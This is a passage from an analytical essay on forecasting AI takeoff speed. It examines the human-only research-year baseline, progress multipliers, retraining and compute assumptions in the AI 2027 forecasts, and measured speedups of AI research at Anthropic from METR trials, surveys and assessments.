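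In the interview, Lifland gave the more extreme example of an AI with a multiplier of a million working on software that was already almost as efficient as possible. The AI would make very little progress, though it would transform research if a company had it today. Its multiplier is enormous in both cases because people would make even less progress, so the rate of software improvement can't be worked out from the multiplier alone.

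Lifland corrected the timelines models in May 2025, a month after they came out, after feedback from Peter Johnson. The new versions assume that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress, as the takeoff forecast already did for its later gaps. The correction delayed the median date for an SC by 13 months in the model based on task lengths and by 8 months in the model based on missing abilities. Together with several other changes made at the same time, it moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029 in the first model and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the second.

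The code had a separate interpolation mistake. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant to interpolate only the part of the multiplier above 1, which is the extra speed that AI adds. Halfway between multipliers of 1.1 and 8.5, this gives 1.87. Their code interpolated the whole multiplier and got 3.06, so it overstated how much AI was speeding up research long before the SC. They estimate that the bug made the SC arrive about nine months too early.

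Neither mistake has much effect on the conversion of the takeoff gaps. The bug matters when the starting multiplier is close to 1, because the multiplier and the extra speed then differ greatly. Between 5 and 25 they hardly differ, and interpolating only the extra speed changes the time from SC to SAR from 0.40 years to 0.41. But the mistakes did make a superhuman coder in March 2027 look more likely than it should have, and the whole takeoff forecast depends on that assumption. The forecast is therefore more useful for estimating how long the takeoff would last than when it would happen.

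### A second opinion from FutureSearch

The forecasters from FutureSearch expected less work between SAR and SIAR than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but a slower pace. The acknowledgements of AI 2027 name them as Tom Liptay, Finn Hambly, Sergio Abriola and Tolga Bilge. These are the two groups' medians, with 80% ranges in brackets and the probable misprint corrected:

| | FutureSearch | Kokotajlo and Lifland |
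|---|---|---|
| SC to SAR, calendar years | 0.55 (0 to 2.1) | 0.3 (0 to 0.95) |
| SAR to SIAR, human-only years | 11.5 (1.75 to 27) | 19 (2.3 to 380) |
| SAR to SIAR, calendar years | 1 (0.1 to 2.1) | 0.3 (0.04 to 5.6) |

The forecasters' medians for the step from SAR to SIAR, 11.5 human-only years and one calendar year, don't fit with Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 25 for the SAR. Even if the multiplier stayed at 25, the step would take less than six months. If it rose tenfold during the step, as Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast, it would have to start at about 4.5 for the step to take a year. They expect a slightly higher multiplier than that from an SC, which can't yet do a researcher's whole job.

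The forecasters may really have thought an SAR would help so little. Or their calendar estimate may have included delays that have nothing to do with how fast research can go, such as a company pausing to test its AI for safety. A progress multiplier isn't meant to cover such delays. The published medians don't show which explanation is right.

The forecasters may also have had a reason to expect less work. Their median date for an SC was 2033, compared with 2030 for Lifland and 2028 for Jurkovic, but they were asked to assume an SAR in 2027 when estimating the step to a SIAR. As Lifland pointed out on AXRP, if AI reaches an early milestone sooner than expected, that suggests each advance takes less compute and research than people thought, so later milestones are probably closer too. Assuming an SAR in 2027 should therefore change the estimates of someone who expected an SC in 2033 more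 than those of someone who expected an SC in 2028.

The two groups also disagree about how slow a takeoff could plausibly be. The forecasters thought the step from SAR to SIAR would typically take longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, but they gave only a 10% chance that it would take more than 2.1 years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's slow case is almost three times that long, mostly because they allowed for much more work.

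### What fixed multipliers leave out

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation never varies the multipliers, so the calendar range for each step is essentially the human-only range divided by a constant. It reflects their uncertainty about the amount of work, but not about how fast it would be done.

Their most detailed estimate of the SAR's speed multiplier was very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 8 to 139. If the multiplier still rose tenfold by the SIAR, a 19-year gap would take 11 months starting from 8 and less than three weeks starting from 139.

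The forecast uses a fixed multiplier for the SC, but Lifland and Jurkovic treated it as uncertain in the companion forecast. Jurkovic's median was 5.5, with an 80% range of 2 to 20, and Lifland's was 8.5, with a range of 2.5 to 40. If the human-only gap between SC and SAR is exactly 4 years and the multiplier rises fivefold during it, the step would take between 18 days and almost ten months over Lifland's range. The longest of these times is 16 times the shortest, while the human-only range for this gap, 1.5 to 10 years, spans less than a factor of seven. The forecast therefore leaves out the larger of the two uncertainties for this step.

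Including uncertainty about the multiplier would change the slow end most. If the gap is not zero, the human-only range alone converts to between 0.15 and 1 calendar year. If the multiplier of 5 has the same relative uncertainty as Lifland's estimate and is independent of the gap, the range widens to between about 0.07 and 2.1 years. The range for the step from SAR to SIAR would change less, from about 0.04–6 years to about 0.03–7 years, because the amount of work is already so uncertain.

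However, the gap and the multiplier may not be independent. If progress depends mainly on how many experiments a company can run, people with a fixed supply of chips will need a long time to cross the gap, and adding AI researchers won't speed them up much. Long gaps and low multipliers would then occur together. A gap of 60 human-only years between SAR and SIAR takes 11 months if the SAR's multiplier is 25, but almost three years if it is 8.

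Other kinds of uncertainty would partly cancel out. For example, requiring an SAR to have broader skills lengthens the gap before it but also raises its multiplier. A forecaster including uncertainty about the multipliers therefore has to decide why the multipliers might be wrong. A shortage of compute makes a slow takeoff more likely, while a demanding definition of the SAR affects the length of the takeoff much less.

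## Where the human-only baseline misleads

The human-only baseline is easiest to picture when people could do the work in a few years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median for the step from a superhuman coder (SC) to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is 4 years, and a company might well spend that long on it. For the later gaps, a forecaster has to picture people spending decades or longer improving an AI that is far better at research than they are, using the same chips throughout.

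### Discoveries that people could never make

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI eventually to make discoveries that human civilization never could have made, just as people have made discoveries that chimpanzees never could. People working without AI would never finish a step that depends on such a discovery, so the human-only gap is infinite. The progress multiplier is also infinite, because people alone would make no progress. Dividing the gap by the multiplier therefore gives no definite time for the step, even if the AI would need only two months.

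Kokotajlo and Lifland say they aren't sure how to handle this. In their scenario the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest reading such a number as a mixture. AI might be 1,000 times as fast as people in some fields, much faster in others and infinitely faster in the rest, which in effect "averages out" to a million.

The average comes out that way only under the odd assumption that AI takes no time on work where its multiplier is infinite. If AI is 1,000 times as fast as people at a thousandth of the work and does the rest in no time, it finishes the whole job a million times as fast. But if AI makes a humanly impossible discovery, its multiplier for that discovery is infinite even if the work took a year. It's also unclear what "a thousandth of the work" would mean, because the impossible part makes up all of the work when measured in human-only years.

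They also say that the story would go basically the same way if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. That is fair for the years after artificial superintelligence (ASI) arrives, but not if the impossible discovery comes earlier, on the way from a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) to ASI.

The simulation behind the forecast can produce enormous but finite gaps, and it divides each by the same average speedup. For the last step that speedup is 594, so a gap of a million human-only years becomes about 1,700 calendar years. If the gap is that long only because people are bad at the research, the speedup should be larger too, and the AI might finish in months.

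The gap between two milestones becomes infinite only if people could never find a method that works. Many superhuman abilities don't cause this problem. People have built chess programs that play better than any person ever could, because they only had to find a method that produces good play.

Training data might be an obstacle of this kind. Companies now improve their data by augmenting text from the internet, paying experts to demonstrate skilled work, and building tasks where an AI has to reproduce software that people wrote. According to Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, all these methods draw on what people can already do, so they stop helping once AI is better than the experts. AI would then have to make better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, partly because reinforcement learning, in which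 a model learns from scored attempts, can already produce data of superhuman quality. People can set up that kind of training too, so the obstacle might make the human-only gap longer but not infinite.

A forecaster who thinks a step includes a discovery that people could never make can estimate the time for that discovery separately and apply the AI speedup only to the rest of the step. Suppose the step needs one such discovery plus 10 human-only years of ordinary research, which AI does 100 times as fast. The ordinary research takes 0.1 years, or about five weeks. The forecaster guesses the time for the discovery directly, say two months, and adds it to the five weeks. Human experience doesn't support that guess, but it wouldn't support an infinite multiplier either.

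### What a million years could mean

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that all the AI research people will have done by about the time of the SC equals 10 years of work at the 2025 pace. Their median gap between SIAR and ASI, 95 years, is more than nine times that much work. The top of their range, a million years, is 100,000 times as much, and longer than the roughly 300,000 years our species has existed.

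A figure like a million years is hard to take literally, because a company that lasted that long would have to replace its staff some 25,000 times. The definition fixes the number of researchers, but each generation would inherit better mathematics, textbooks and training from the last. After a few centuries, the staff might have little in common with the one in the definition.

The staff would also get a million years of experiments. Even at the median, people would have 95 years of computing on the company's chips to get from SIAR to ASI, while AI would have two months. With enough time, people could find designs by chance that they would never have thought of. A very long human-only gap might therefore mean that people lack the necessary insight and have to rely on trial and error. An AI with that insight could skip most of the search, so the length of the search is a poor guide to how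 long the AI would take.

But a gap might also be very long because the software has little room left to improve. Everyone, including the AI, would then make slow progress, and dividing the gap by the multiplier would give roughly the right answer. The takeoff would stall until the company got more chips.

A human-only gap of more than a few hundred years is better read as meaning that people wouldn't cross it through software alone. The reason could be limits specific to humans, or it could be that AI would get stuck too, and the forecaster can give each a separate probability. If 20% of the simulated gaps are this long, and half of those are long only because of human limits, the chance that AI gets stuck is 10%.

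### Waiting that faster thought doesn't shorten

Many improvements help only after a company has trained a new model with them, and in early 2025 training a leading model took about three months. By the conversion formula, the entire step from SIAR to ASI takes 58 days, which is less time than one such training run.

Delays from training runs are easy to miss in a human-only forecast, because a few runs add little to 95 years of human work. Suppose the step required two consecutive 100-day runs. If research stopped during the runs, the step would take 258 days, and the average speedup would fall from 594 to about 134. If research continued during the runs, the step would still take at least 200 days.

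Kokotajlo and Lifland reply in a footnote that the company in their scenario generally doesn't train models from scratch after the SC. It continues training its existing models, sometimes after training a new model on an old one's outputs. That avoids much of the wait, but only if the new algorithms work on models built with the old algorithms.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, estimates that software progress would still accelerate if models had to be retrained, but that its pace would take about 20% longer to double. If retraining weren't needed, software efficiency would have to double about five times before the pace of progress doubled. Retraining adds a sixth doubling because the company also has to halve its training time. It can do this by using the extra efficiency to train an equally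 capable model with half the compute, provided it can still spread the training over all its chips.

One extra doubling matters more if progress would otherwise accelerate quickly, as it does in AI 2027. Its median forecast implies a returns parameter (r) of 2.8 between SAR and SIAR, which means the pace of progress doubles after about 1.6 doublings. If those doublings are roughly comparable to Davidson's, retraining raises that 1.6 to 2.6, an increase of almost two-thirds.

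Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model that starts when AI takes over the research, with software efficiency doubling about once a month. That is roughly ten times the 2025 pace. In one version, better algorithms help at once. In the other, the company spends half its compute on continual retraining. These are the months until AI capabilities become infinite in the model, which in reality would mean reaching some limit:

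| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 100 days | First training run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining roughly triples the length of the takeoff if the first training run took 100 days, and roughly doubles it if the run took 30 days. The delay is far more than 20% because the company in the spreadsheet hasn't shortened its training runs as research sped up. Retraining therefore delays a sudden takeoff much more than a gradual one. Forethought concludes that a takeoff in under ten months is unlikely unless training runs have already shrunk to about a month, or improvements that need no retraining are large.

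The AI Futures Project left retraining out of its model until August 2026. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simulation of the leading company's training runs and got a somewhat slower takeoff. Real AI research has many more steps than the model, and some of them may have to happen one after another, so Brendan Halstead gave a 25% chance that takeoff must take at least six months, counting from an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff to one that matches the top experts at virtually every cognitive task. They were cautious because they had overlooked retraining until recently and might be overlooking similar delays.

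A forecaster can account for such waits by adding them after dividing the human-only years by the multiplier. The multipliers of 5 and 25 already include time spent waiting for ordinary experiments, so the forecaster should add only the waits they leave out.

### Chips that never increase

Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the arrival of ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100. The forecast holds training compute fixed, so its 10% chance that ASI is more than 70 years away applies only to a company that trains nothing larger than the SC in that time.

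The assumption about compute growth hardly matters in a fast takeoff. The AI 2027 team estimates that a year of compute growth in the mid-2020s was worth about one human-only year. Between SAR and SIAR, AI does about 64 human-only years of research per calendar year, so one more would make almost no difference.

The forecast counts only growth in the research stock and leaves out growth in compute, which matters a great deal in a slow takeoff, when software has run into diminishing returns. Suppose the research stock has reached 1,000 human-only years. Doubling it takes another 1,000, which is four calendar years at a multiplier of 250. A company that doubled its compute every year would have 16 times as much by then, and could train much larger models and run many more experiments.

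AI could also speed up the supply of chips. The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model lets compute grow but leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland adjusted its results mainly for this reason. The adjustment raised the chance of getting from full automation of coding to ASI within one year only from 26% to 30%, but raised the chance within three years from 43% to 60%. In August 2026 Halstead made a similar adjustment by capping the length of each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or leaving it uncapped, with equal probability. Halstead thought that a full account of AI's effect on hardware would make takeoffs longer than five years quite unlikely.

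On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years from full automation of coding to superintelligence, and an 80th percentile of ten years or a bit more. The median is longer than the thirteen months in the April 2025 forecast, partly because the newer estimate starts from an easier milestone. The slow cases are still much shorter than before.

However, growth in compute won't make every slow takeoff fast. Lifland expects that growth to slow a lot in the 2030s, so a forecaster shouldn't extend the growth rates of the 2020s for decades. The fixed-compute estimate is reasonable for a takeoff of about a year. For a longer takeoff, a forecaster needs a model in which the growth rate of compute changes over time.

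### A different route to the same milestone

AI systems might not do the same research as people. A company with 200,000 very fast AI researchers and the same chips as before has far more thinking time per experiment than a human company. It might work on theory, or on ideas it can test with tiny experiments, where people would have run a few large ones.

Kokotajlo and Lifland know that AI could lead to different research agendas, but they tell forecasters to reduce the differences to a single dimension "for simplicity". This works in principle because the multiplier compares total progress, and an AI that finds a better approach makes more progress. However, people estimate the multiplier by imagining their current projects going faster.

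Suppose there are two ways to reach the next milestone. The usual way would take people 20 years, mostly spent on large experiments, and AI could do it 20 times as fast. The other would take people 60 years because it needs a lot of theory, but AI could do it 1,000 times as fast.

| | Human-only years | AI speedup on this route | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large experiments | 20 | 20 | 1 year |
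| Mostly theory | 60 | 1,000 | 22 days |

The AI company would choose theory and finish in 22 days. The human-only gap is 20 years because people would choose the other route, so the correct multiplier is about 333. A survey about today's projects would suggest a multiplier of 20, which would make the forecast far too slow. Applying the speedup for theory to the 20-year gap would make the forecast too fast, giving a forecast of one week.

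When Lifland adjusted the results of the December 2025 model, one reason for expecting a faster takeoff was that companies could switch to research that needs less compute. How much this helps depends on whether such research produces useful results, and a company that has always had plenty of chips may never have learned whether it does.

The route also affects where the next gap starts. At each milestone in the thought experiment, people receive the latest AI and try to improve it. By the SIAR, AI systems would have done most of the work of designing that AI, and people might need years to understand it before they could improve it. The rules allow newly hired researchers time to adapt to the company and its AIs, but don't specify whether the time the whole staff needs to understand an AI-built system counts toward the gap.

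One alternative is to model individual experiments instead of a single quantity of progress. In early 2024 Lifland wrote a model with a pool of possible experiments, each with its own value and implementation time. AI and people could choose different experiments from the same pool. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach had promise but didn't have time to explore it in detail.

### The imagined staff

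A multiplier depends on the people in the comparison as well as on the AI. Suppose AI makes a company with 1,000 researchers ten times as fast as they would be without it. The company then dismisses 900 researchers, and progress continues at the same pace because AI was doing their work. If research speed rises with the square root of the number of staff, the remaining 100 would work only about a third as fast without AI as the original 1,000. The company's multiplier has therefore risen from 10 to about 32 with no change in the AI.

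Dismissing researchers could also bring a milestone closer, because the number of copies required for an SC depends on the size of the human staff. A company that cut its research staff from 2,000 to 100 would need 3,000 copies instead of 60,000.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's projected staff avoids both problems, but it resembles any company's real staff less the longer a takeoff lasts. It also has skills that real researchers may be losing. Lifland said on AXRP that the people in this kind of comparison should have no trouble adjusting to work without AI, even though real employees would be using it constantly by then.

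Lifland and colleagues use the newer definition of an SAR, which compares the AI with the world's best human team, so a company can't reach the milestone by firing people. A multiplier is still relative to a particular staff, and two multipliers are comparable only if both use the same one. In the example, a multiplier of 32 relative to 100 people and a multiplier of 10 relative to 1,000 describe the same AI.

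### Two common misreadings

The human-only gaps from SC to ASI add up to 118 years, but that doesn't mean people without AI would build ASI in about 2145. Outside the thought experiment, companies would keep buying chips and hiring researchers. If hiring alone made research 10% faster each year, companies would finish the 118 years of work in about 26 years, and more compute would shorten the time further.

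The other mistake is to add or subtract medians. Suppose two consecutive steps each take 1, 2 or 12 months, with equal probability. The median for each is 2 months, and adding them gives 4. But the total exceeds a year if either step takes 12 months, which happens in five of the nine equally likely combinations, so the median total is 13 months.

The gap between median dates can also mislead. On AXRP, Lifland's median dates for full automation of coding and for AI that matches the top experts at virtually everything were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. A reader who subtracted the dates would think he expected a takeoff more than twice as slow.

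## Checking the baseline against measured speedups

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland could only speculate about how AI would change AI research. By late 2026, researchers at AI companies wrote very little code by hand, and forecasters could start to measure the speedup. Their estimates range from 1.04 times to about 12 times, partly because they measured different things.

### From more code to faster progress

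Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes engineers at coding. Labour uplift covers everything researchers do, including reading, meetings and deciding what to try. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that with a labour uplift of 4, the company would be equally happy to keep AI or to have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour without it.

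The progress multiplier, which measures how much faster the software improves, is usually lower than labour uplift because research also needs chips. AI progress as a whole speeds up even less, because part of it comes from growing training compute.

An eightfold increase in code output can correspond to only a 40% increase in the speed of AI progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR assumed that coding had taken up half of researchers' time and that AI helped with nothing else. Under the formula that lets extra code partly make up for a lack of other work, labour uplift is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Greenblatt has suggested weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute in research, which gives a progress multiplier of 2.8^0.55, or about 1.8. If software supplies half of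 AI progress and compute keeps growing as before, overall progress is (1.8 + 1)/2 = 1.4 times as fast.

The step from code to labour uplift depends surprisingly little on how well code can replace other work. If it replaces other work poorly, researchers who can code faster will spend less of their time coding. In one of Kwa's examples, coding falls from 50% of their time to 17%, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. If code replaces other work easily, they spend almost all their time coding and need to code only 4.2 times as fast to produce the same amount. Labour uplift is about 2.75 in the first case and 3.07 in the second, a much smaller difference than a forecaster would expect from the coding speeds alone.

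A weaker assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code now takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same work, the real increase in output is 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of labour uplift falls to about 2. Researchers also use AI to build things they would never have built by hand, such as a diagram of every dependency in a project, and some of these contribute little to the research. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though others at METR disagree.

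### The vanishing control group

The most direct way to measure coding uplift is to randomize access to AI. In METR's first such trial, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers described each task they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% sooner with AI, a speedup of about 1.2. The 47 new recruits finished 4% sooner, a speedup of 1.04. Both confidence intervals include the possibility of no speedup.

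METR thinks these figures are probably too low because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did join, 30 to 50% said they were choosing not to submit some tasks. One avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from joining.

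A trial can miss most of AI's effect if it leaves out a few tasks. Suppose AI speeds up 70% of a developer's work by a factor of 1.04 and the other 30% by a factor of ten. The overall speedup is about 1.4, but if the developer submits only the tasks in the first group, the measured speedup will be 1.04.

The remaining tasks were also hard to compare. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

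Human-only research years depend on a comparison with people who work without AI, who are becoming harder to find. METR has considered running shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, which would stop people from withholding individual tasks from the study, but even more people might then refuse to take part. A lab could create a control group by ordering its researchers to stop using AI for a month, but they would be out of practice at working without it, unlike the staff in the thought experiment, who are used to it.

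### Asking researchers how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because nobody has to give up AI. In Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, the estimated uplift was 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues used these figures to estimate how fast coding uplift was growing. The part above 1 had risen from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the second figure, was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend.

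People disagree about what the survey figure of 4 measures. Lifland and colleagues treated it as coding uplift, while Kwa described it as an increase in researchers' output. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was giving a fourfold labour uplift. Greenblatt's estimate for all research labour was 1.7, according to a private communication cited by Lifland and colleagues. Kokotajlo's median for coding uplift alone was only 2.

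The wording of the question also matters. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked how much more *value* they created with AI, because asking about speed can mislead. A researcher who uses AI to make an interactive dashboard in an hour may have saved days of work, but without AI a simple chart might have been enough.

Even a well-worded survey relies on people knowing how fast they would have been without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey, used in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The rise from 1.25 to 4 is better evidence than either figure alone, because the growth rate would be the same if staff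 exaggerated both figures by the same factor. But staff may exaggerate more as they grow more enthusiastic about AI.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked at how fast Anthropic's models were improving rather than how fast people work. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

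METR spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

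Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. They thought that other factors had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lifland and colleagues combined the two estimates and concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7. (Greenblatt's 1.7 is a separate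 figure, for labour.) They calculated that this was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August they had judged that progress was running at only 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace.

The public can see evidence that progress sped up, but has to trust METR's judgement about how much of that was due to AI. Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with the current pace and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

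Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below 2 in its private report and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report.

### How much labour uplift a doubling needs

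A doubling of overall progress would require a very large labour uplift. This table uses Greenblatt's weights and assumes that software supplies half of AI progress:

| Labour uplift | Where the figure comes from | Progress multiplier | Speed of all AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Greenblatt's estimate | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 | Eight times as much code | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey, if it measured all labour | 2.1 | 1.6 |
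| 7.4 | Needed to double progress | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | Informal reports from Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

Greenblatt had expected AI progress to go only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, which fits the first row. A doubling needs more than four times as much labour uplift as Greenblatt had estimated. Using slightly different assumptions, Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of progress at first takes an uplift of 4 to 9. Sustaining that pace takes more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guessed that the figure was now about 10. Some Anthropic staff informally report a similar uplift of 12, though staff reports have been unreliable before.

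The table also leaves out the difference between a past pace and a human-only pace. Suppose the research stock normally grows by 20% a year, and AI triples the speed of software progress for a year. The stock is then 1.44 times as large as it would have been. People continuing from there without AI would face harder problems and improve software at only about 0.7 times the old pace. An AI that keeps software improving at three times the old pace is therefore working 4.3 times as fast as people would on the same problems. If the stock normally grew by 50% a year, the multiplier would be almost 7.

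The progress multiplier at Anthropic could therefore be well above 3 if AI has doubled overall progress, or below 2 if the estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier of 5 for a superhuman coder (SC) looks less extreme than it did in 2025, but this range is too wide to confirm it.

### Using the past as the baseline

METR compared Anthropic with its own past because nobody can observe the company working without AI today. Anthropic's safety policy also uses the company's past as the baseline in its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Under the July 2026 version, as Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automated research is the cause, rather than more compute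 or other inputs.

In April, Anthropic had described its test as AI causing a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The July wording specifies which past pace to compare against and includes a speedup that the company expects but has not yet seen. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that models from as early as July had crossed it. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

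A past baseline uses progress that was actually observed, but comparing against it combines the effect of AI help with everything else that has changed, such as hiring, compute growth and lucky discoveries. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People invented those models, so a baseline that ended just before they arrived would make a human discovery look like a speedup from AI. Anthropic likewise credited the gains it could identify in Mythos Preview to human research.

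A baseline that is too recent causes the opposite error. Anthropic's staff had some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so METR's comparison leaves out whatever speedup AI already gave them. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by using a baseline from before AI contributed much, but the older the baseline, the less its research resembles today's.

### When the present stops being human-only

Forecasting models can also use the present as a baseline by assuming that AI hasn't yet changed the pace of research much. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model assumed that effective compute was growing as fast as it would have with only human researchers, which was simpler to simulate. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, this assumption made the model's forecasts of progress too fast.

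Suppose, for example, that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles three times a year. Effective compute would also double three times a year without AI help, but it doubles 3.5 times with AI help. A forecaster who uses the human-only rate will conclude that each doubling of task length takes one doubling of effective compute, when it takes about 1.17.

Suppose a milestone is seven doublings of task length away. The forecaster thinks it needs seven doublings of effective compute, which will take two years at the true rate of 3.5 a year. But task lengths are doubling only three times a year, so if nothing speeds up further, the milestone is 2.3 years away. The forecaster has counted AI's help twice, once in the trend in task lengths and again in the growth of effective compute.

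Lifland and colleagues removed this bias when they stopped treating today's pace as the human-only pace. The same mistake is easy to make when estimating a gap in human-only years. If someone judges that the next milestone requires as much software progress as last year produced, and AI doubled the speed of that progress, the gap is two human-only years. Calling it one year and then dividing by the multiplier would make the forecast time half as long as it should be.

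### Better experiments than the experts

The measurements so far are about speed, but a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also has to match the best human's research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* tests how well models design experiments and learn from them. It had the same coding agent run every model's experiments so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the result. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt by any of 24 human experts on each problem.

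This is a demanding comparison, since the best attempt on each problem can come from a different person. It suggests that on some well-defined problems, AI has already passed the experts at one of the skills Kokotajlo and Lifland expected it to learn last. That makes a short gap between an SC and an SAR, or perhaps no gap, more plausible.

The *TasteVal* result does not make Opus 5.5 an SAR. A lab's best researcher also has to decide which problems are worth a year of work and thousands of chips, and *TasteVal* doesn't test that skill. The 24 experts may not include anyone as good as the best researcher at a leading company, which is the standard in the 2025 definition of an SAR. The best researcher also runs large projects, where a mistake may not show up for months.

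If all of a lab's experiments became 2.3 times as informative for the compute they used, research would go only about 1.5 times as fast (2.3^0.45) under Greenblatt's weights. That speedup is relative to a lab whose experiments were all as good as the best experts', so the speedup over a real lab, where researchers vary in skill, could be larger.

### Why the gaps remain untested

Better measurements of speed would still not show how long the human-only gaps are. Suppose a company goes from an SC to an SAR in five months. That would fit Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate of 4 human-only years at an average speedup of about ten, but it would fit 1.2 years at an average speedup of three equally well. To tell these apart, someone would have to measure the progress multiplier during those five months, when even fewer researchers would be willing or able to work without AI.

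Beyond the SAR, there isn't even a partial record to compare with. All speedups measured so far come from AI that still works alongside human researchers, and no team has worked unaided to improve an AI that is better at research than they are. A lab that had such an AI could time a team making one small improvement without its help, but it would still have to extrapolate from that to the 19 years that Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate for the next gap.

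## Other ways to measure the same gaps

Forecasters can also measure the gap between two milestones in years of progress at the recent pace, multiples of effective compute, or improvements in AI's research taste. These units don't require imagining a company working without AI, and they are backed by more data than human-only years, but each one leaves something out.

### Years of recent progress

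A year of recent progress is the amount AI improved, from all causes together, in a typical year of some recent period. People can picture it because they lived through it. Forethought points out that three such years took the field from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and three more from ChatGPT to the reasoning model o3. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also use the current pace as their reference point in the second *International AI Safety Report*. They find it plausible that progress to 2030 will slow, continue at that pace or accelerate dramatically.

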